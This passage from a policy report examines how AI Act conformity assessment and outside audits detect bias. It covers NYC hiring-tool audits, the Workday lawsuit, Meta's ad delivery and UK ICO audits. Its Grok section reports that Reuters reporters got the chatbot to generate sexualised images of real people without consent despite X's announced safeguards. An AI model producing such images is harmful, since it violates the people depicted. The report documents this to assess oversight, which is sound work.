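Supporters of internal control argue that the provider knows its system best and already has the data and staff to test it. Outside assessment takes time, and its cost burdens small companies most. If a provider finds that its filter holds back women's files, it should release a correction within days, not wait months for a certificate. In its recitals, the Act also gives professional certifiers' lack of experience with these risks as a reason to limit outside assessment, at least at first.

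Mittelstadt calls self-assessment "a weaker form of oversight" than assessment by an outside body. The provider designs the test and judges the result. Customers see a CE marking, which looks the same whether the tests were thorough or careless. None of the providers or deployers FRA interviewed had assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way, so there is little reason to assume that providers will do this well unprompted.

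A provider's financial incentive to test its system depends partly on how likely an authority is to discover skipped tests. As a rough example, if proper tests cost €300,000 and the fine for skipping them is €3 million, a provider that cared only about money would run them only if it put the chance of discovery above 10%. If an authority picks 20 of 1,000 systems at random each year, a given system has a 2% chance of being picked in one year and about a 10% chance over five. With a fine of €15 million, the break-even chance of discovery would be 2%. For large companies, the maximum fine for most breaches of the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Lawsuits and demanding customers add to the incentive, but a provider may expect a fine much smaller than the maximum.

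Outside assessment also has an incentive problem, because providers pay the notified bodies that assess them. In the CV example, a notified body that only read the file would also have missed the filter's effect. Independent testing of the complete system is what matters, and a market surveillance authority can do that without a certificate.

The case for internal control is therefore strong for routine updates and weaker for the first release of a screener that hundreds of employers will use. Under the Act, the Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring, credit and the other Annex III areas, after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. To learn how well internal control works, authorities would need to check some systems at random, because systems that attract complaints are not typical.

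### Whether the authorities are ready

The Act's governance rules have applied since August 2025, but member states were late in setting up their authorities, which contributed to the postponement of the high-risk duties. The amendments require the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but they do not guarantee a particular number because staffing is subject to the normal budget procedure.

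Staffing will limit how many checks like the one above an authority can do. If each check takes 60 working days of engineers', reviewers' and lawyers' time, a team of four people who each work 200 days a year can do about 13 a year, or fewer if providers contest its requests. Authorities can do more by sharing test CVs and code, particularly when the same screener is sold in several countries.

Regulators will also receive some information without asking. Certain deployers must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. These deployers are mainly public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that assess people for credit or for life and health insurance. They will have to send the results to the market surveillance authority, which can use them to decide where to look first. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the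 Commission is taking comments on a template for the assessments until 15 January 2027. Most private employers do not have to do these assessments, so hiring tools will be harder to find this way than benefits assistants.

Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, with some researchers and members of the European Parliament, urge the EU to build the capacity to verify what AI companies declare about themselves. The letter concerns the most advanced general-purpose models, and only a handful of companies supply declarations about those. Far more companies will supply hiring, credit and benefits tools, and national authorities will be responsible for most of the verification from December 2027.

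## What audits and investigations have found so far

The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems do not apply yet, so the outside checks on record were made under other laws, mostly in hiring. Few of the auditors and investigators could see inside the system they were checking, and even fewer tested whether a measure against bias or harm had worked.

### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check each tool every year. Employers must post a summary of the results on their websites and tell applicants that they use the tool.

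*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains that the auditor calculates a selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. The auditor then uses these rates to calculate each group's selection rate ratio, for which the law sets no minimum. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and they do not have to examine bias by age or disability.

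The median is a poor substitute for an employer's real cut-off. The invented tool used earlier gives group A an average score of 60 and group B an average of 56, with a standard deviation of 10. If the groups are the same size, the median is 58, and 58% of A and 42% of B score above it, a ratio of 0.73. An employer could publish that ratio whether it shortlists everyone above 50, where the real ratio is 0.86, or only those above 70, where it is 0.51.

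Few employers published anything in the first months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The missing reports do not prove that the other employers broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides whether the law covers its use of a tool, and outsiders cannot check.

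An employer may also keep a bad result to itself. The maximum penalty of $1,500 a day adds up to $547,500 a year, and *Null Compliance* points out that a discrimination case can cost much more. Withholding bad results may partly explain why nearly all the ratios it found were above 0.8, the four-fifths threshold.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because an audit contains many ratios. If 4% of all ratios were below 0.8 and were spread randomly across audits, 56% of audits with 20 ratios would contain at least one. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, so an audit by sex alone would have missed them.

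In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the auditors left these people out of the ratios. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of exactly 0.8. If 25 more women applied without stating their sex, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.64 (if the tool rejected them all) to 1.04 (if it selected them all). When Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the published ratios, 70% of the lower limits were below 0.8. That is a worst case, since it assigns all the missing people to one group at a time. When they instead spread the missing people across groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, that share fell to 28%.

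The law allows invented test data when there are too few real applicants, and 16% of the audit reports used it. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results could not show how the tool scores people. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so a company can post an audit that includes hardly any of its own applicants.

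None of this shows whether a correction worked. The researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, and some successors seemed to use data from the same period as the first report. Without version numbers, nobody could tell whether a ratio had changed because the vendor had retrained the tool or because different people had applied. *Null Compliance* notes that auditors typically have no direct access to the vendor's training data or the workings of its software, so they had little chance of finding out either.

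*Auditing the Audits* has two employees of the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination, among its authors. The paper's data and code are public, so anyone can recalculate its figures.

### The audit of the city's enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". The Comptroller's audit covered the first two years of enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential violations.

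They found these by reading more carefully, without testing software. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, lists the subjects as the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. The department had used neither the city's existing formal procedure for such reviews nor the technology office that could have helped. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI, sells these bias audits and so has an interest in how strictly the city enforces the law, but DLA Piper describes the main findings in the same way.

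The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's information line with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. The department nevertheless replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. A low number of complaints would be weak evidence of compliance even if every call got through, because rejected applicants rarely know what software the employer used.

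The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to consult the technology office and ask for demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. New York's experience suggests that EU authorities' power to act without a complaint will achieve little if they lack the staff or the will to use it.

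### Colorado's unused law

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the closest American equivalent of the EU's high-risk rules, but it never took effect. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination, and deployers to assess their systems every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. The new law focuses on transparency, documentation and consumers' rights when automated tools materially influence important decisions about them.

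ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* confirms that the new law drops the duty of care and the annual assessments, in which a company might have recorded whether a bias correction worked. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and could seek a penalty of up to $20,000 per violation if, for example, a company failed to disclose its screening tool.

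Colorado's replacement law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though enforcement may start later. Elon Musk's AI company xAI is challenging the law in court, and the legal news site LawFuel reported that a court order suspends enforcement until 14 days after the judge rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI will make that request only after the state finishes writing the detailed rules. Colorado has no enforcement record yet for providers to learn from.

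### The lawsuit against Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is the US case that comes closest to testing a hiring tool in court. Workday sells recruitment software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023 after employers using its software rejected more than 100 of his applications. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), some plaintiffs received rejections within hours, which they regard as a sign that no person had read their applications. They also argue that Mobley's degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, could have revealed his race.

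The judge, Rita Lin, rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, but let the plaintiffs argue that its tools disadvantage protected groups in practice. In May 2025, she provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective claim. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that she let most of the remaining claims go ahead in June 2026. One of them is that the software uses gaps in employment as a proxy for disability. Law360's case page, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, records that Workday failed to get permission for an immediate appeal in July.

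The parties now dispute whether applicants can sue as a group. On 14 September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to do so over their claims of discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked the judge to dissolve the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's two filings, in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each employer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

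Nearly four years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether the tools are biased. The plaintiffs can demand data that an outside researcher could never obtain, but this has not been enough for the age claim. According to Workday, their expert did not analyse age because the data contain no ages, and gave no opinion on causes. Without age data, neither side can easily show whether a tool is fair to older applicants. In the EU, a provider would have less excuse for not recording age, since the law does not specially protect data on it.

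Workday also compares employers that used the disputed features with employers that did not, but this is a poor test of the software. The people who joined the case had applied to 112 employers that used at least one of the features and to nearly 500 that used none, and they reported the same outcomes from both, rejection or silence. People join such a case because employers turned them down, so almost everyone in it will report rejections, whatever the software did. A useful comparison would need the selection rates of all applicants, by age, with the feature on and off.

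The plaintiffs' rejections are also weak evidence, because by the plaintiffs' own figures roughly 92% of applications made through the software in 2024 led to no offer. Citing a Workday witness, the plaintiffs say employers received more than 356 million applications that year and made more than 27 million offers. Workday told Sellers's publication that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups, but its statement gave no metric, sample size or result.

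### Facebook's job adverts

Using only an advertiser's account, the campaign group Global Witness found that Facebook showed some job adverts mostly to men and others mostly to women. The group placed real job adverts without targeting either sex and let Facebook's delivery system decide who saw them. According to its UK complaint, men made up 96% of the people who saw an advert for mechanics and 75% of those who saw one for pilots. Women made up 95% of the audience for nursery nurse jobs and 77% for psychologist jobs.

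If equal numbers of men and women could have seen the mechanic advert, women saw it at one twenty-fourth of the men's rate, a ratio of 0.04. That gap exceeds any reasonable tolerance, but the test could not show its cause. The system may have learned from past clicks, or other advertisers may have been paying more to reach women.

Global Witness repeated the test in other countries, six in all. It then worked with the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann and French partners to take the results to equality bodies. On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta, Facebook's owner, had indirectly discriminated on the basis of sex. *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, 2025) reports that the institute found Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm to prevent this.

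Such a simple test could succeed because its results shifted the burden of proof to Meta. According to the Dutch law firm Prakken d'Oliveira, they were enough to establish a presumption of discrimination. Meta then had to show that its algorithm did not discriminate, and it failed. The campaigners did not need the source code, the parameters or an explanation of the cause. The same approach could work against a CV screener if applicants could obtain selection rates by group, but employers in Europe rarely publish these.

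France's equalities regulator, the Défenseur des droits, reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025. According to NDTV, it recommended that Meta make its job adverts non-discriminatory and report its measures within three months. Meta replied, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options." Neither ruling is legally binding or sets a figure that a corrected system would have to reach, but someone could check a correction cheaply by placing the same adverts again.

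In 2022 Meta settled a case in which the US Justice Department had accused it of discriminating in the delivery of housing adverts. Meta built a system that compares the sex and estimated ethnicity of the people who have seen an advert with those of everyone eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery to narrow the difference. The two sides agreed on targets. By the end of 2023, for example, the difference by sex had to be at most 10% for 91.7% of the housing adverts covered. An outside reviewer checked Meta's results against the targets under court supervision.

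The American system is a monitor that also corrects what it measures, rather than fine-tuning or an output filter. The settlement is still the best example among these cases of how to check a measure against bias, because both sides set the metric, the tolerance and the deadline before anyone saw the results. However, it did not require Meta to show that more women or minority users found homes.

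### The UK's audits of recruitment tools

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), audited providers of AI tools that find, screen and select job applicants, with the providers' consent. It published its findings in November 2024 without naming the companies.

Some tools let recruiters filter out applicants with certain protected characteristics. Others guessed people's sex and ethnicity from their names, sometimes to monitor bias, but the ICO judged such guesses too inaccurate for that purpose. Some providers had collected far more personal data than they needed and kept it indefinitely, often without the applicants' knowledge. The ICO also said that doing better than chance does not make a tool accurate enough.

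The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, such as testing for accuracy and bias and collecting less data, and the companies accepted all of them at least in part. They responded much better than Meta did to the equality bodies, perhaps because they had volunteered and faced no public accusation. But accepting a recommendation doesn't guarantee that a company will carry it out, and the ICO did not publish selection rates for any tool before and after the changes, so its report cannot show whether applicants were treated more fairly. The companies that volunteered may also be more careful than those that did not.

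### Grok and sexualised images

The best-known recent failure of safeguards on AI outputs fell under platform and online safety law, not the rules for high-risk AI. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to edit photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or less clothing. Some of the pictures showed children. Grok posted the results as public replies, visible to the victims and everyone else.

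Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January 2026. The European Commission had already ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok. On 26 January, it opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission wanted to establish whether X had assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok's functions to the platform, and whether it had submitted the risk report the law requires before such a change. Opening an investigation does not establish that the company broke the law.

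X first limited image generation in public replies to paying users. This made the users easier to identify but did not make the images less harmful. In mid-January it announced technical measures to stop all users, including paying ones, from using Grok to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also said it would block such images in countries where they are illegal. X did not say how often these measures fail.

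Reuters then ran the test that X had not published. Nine reporters gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January, but with so few requests, chance could explain the drop. By then, Grok's public account had largely stopped posting such pictures, but the chatbot still produced them in private.

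A filter can therefore work at one point of access and fail at another. If a benefits agency uses the same model to draft letters and to answer questions in a chat window, the provider has to test the filter in both uses. The reporters could not measure false alarms, such as refusals to edit ordinary holiday photographs, or tell whether X had changed the model, the filter or only Grok's instructions.

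The affair also influenced the AI Act's new ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent. Authorities will have to decide which safeguards are adequate to exempt a provider from the ban, and a figure such as 29 out of 43 would be hard to defend.

### Who finds failures and who checks the corrections

| Case | Who checked | Access | Did the check measure a correction's effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
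| New York bias audits | Auditors hired for the purpose | Selection counts or scores, some of them invented | No |
| New York enforcement audit | State Comptroller | Published audits, the city's files, test calls | No |
| Workday | Plaintiffs and their expert | Data obtained through the court | No court finding yet |
| Facebook job adverts | Global Witness | An advertiser's account | No |
| Facebook housing adverts in the US | An outside reviewer | Meta's delivery results | Yes, against agreed targets |
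| UK recruitment tools | ICO | The companies' cooperation | No published results |
| Grok | Reuters reporters | An ordinary user's account | Yes, in under 100 requests |

People outside the company and the regulator exposed most of these failures. Campaigners found the gap in Facebook's adverts, a rejected applicant started the Workday case, and the victims of Grok's pictures could see them. The main exceptions are the UK audits and Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model, where the city's own pilot showed that bias remained.

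Outsiders can find some kinds of failure much more easily than others. An advertiser can see who received an advert, and anyone can see a picture posted in public, but a rejected job applicant sees only their own rejection, and a benefits claimant may not know that a filter stopped their letter. Few filter failures have been documented in hiring and public benefits, which may be because they are hard to see. The documented cases also can't be used to estimate how often such systems fail, because companies whose systems work well rarely attract a lawsuit or an investigation.

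Only two of the seven checks tested a correction, and in both the testers knew what result to look for. The American settlement specified how far Meta had to narrow the gap in housing adverts, and X had announced exactly which pictures Grok would no longer make. But the Dutch institute told Meta to adjust its algorithm without saying how small the gap had to become. An authority that orders a provider to correct a biased screener under the AI Act could avoid this problem by naming the metric, the tolerance and the date of a repeat test in the order.
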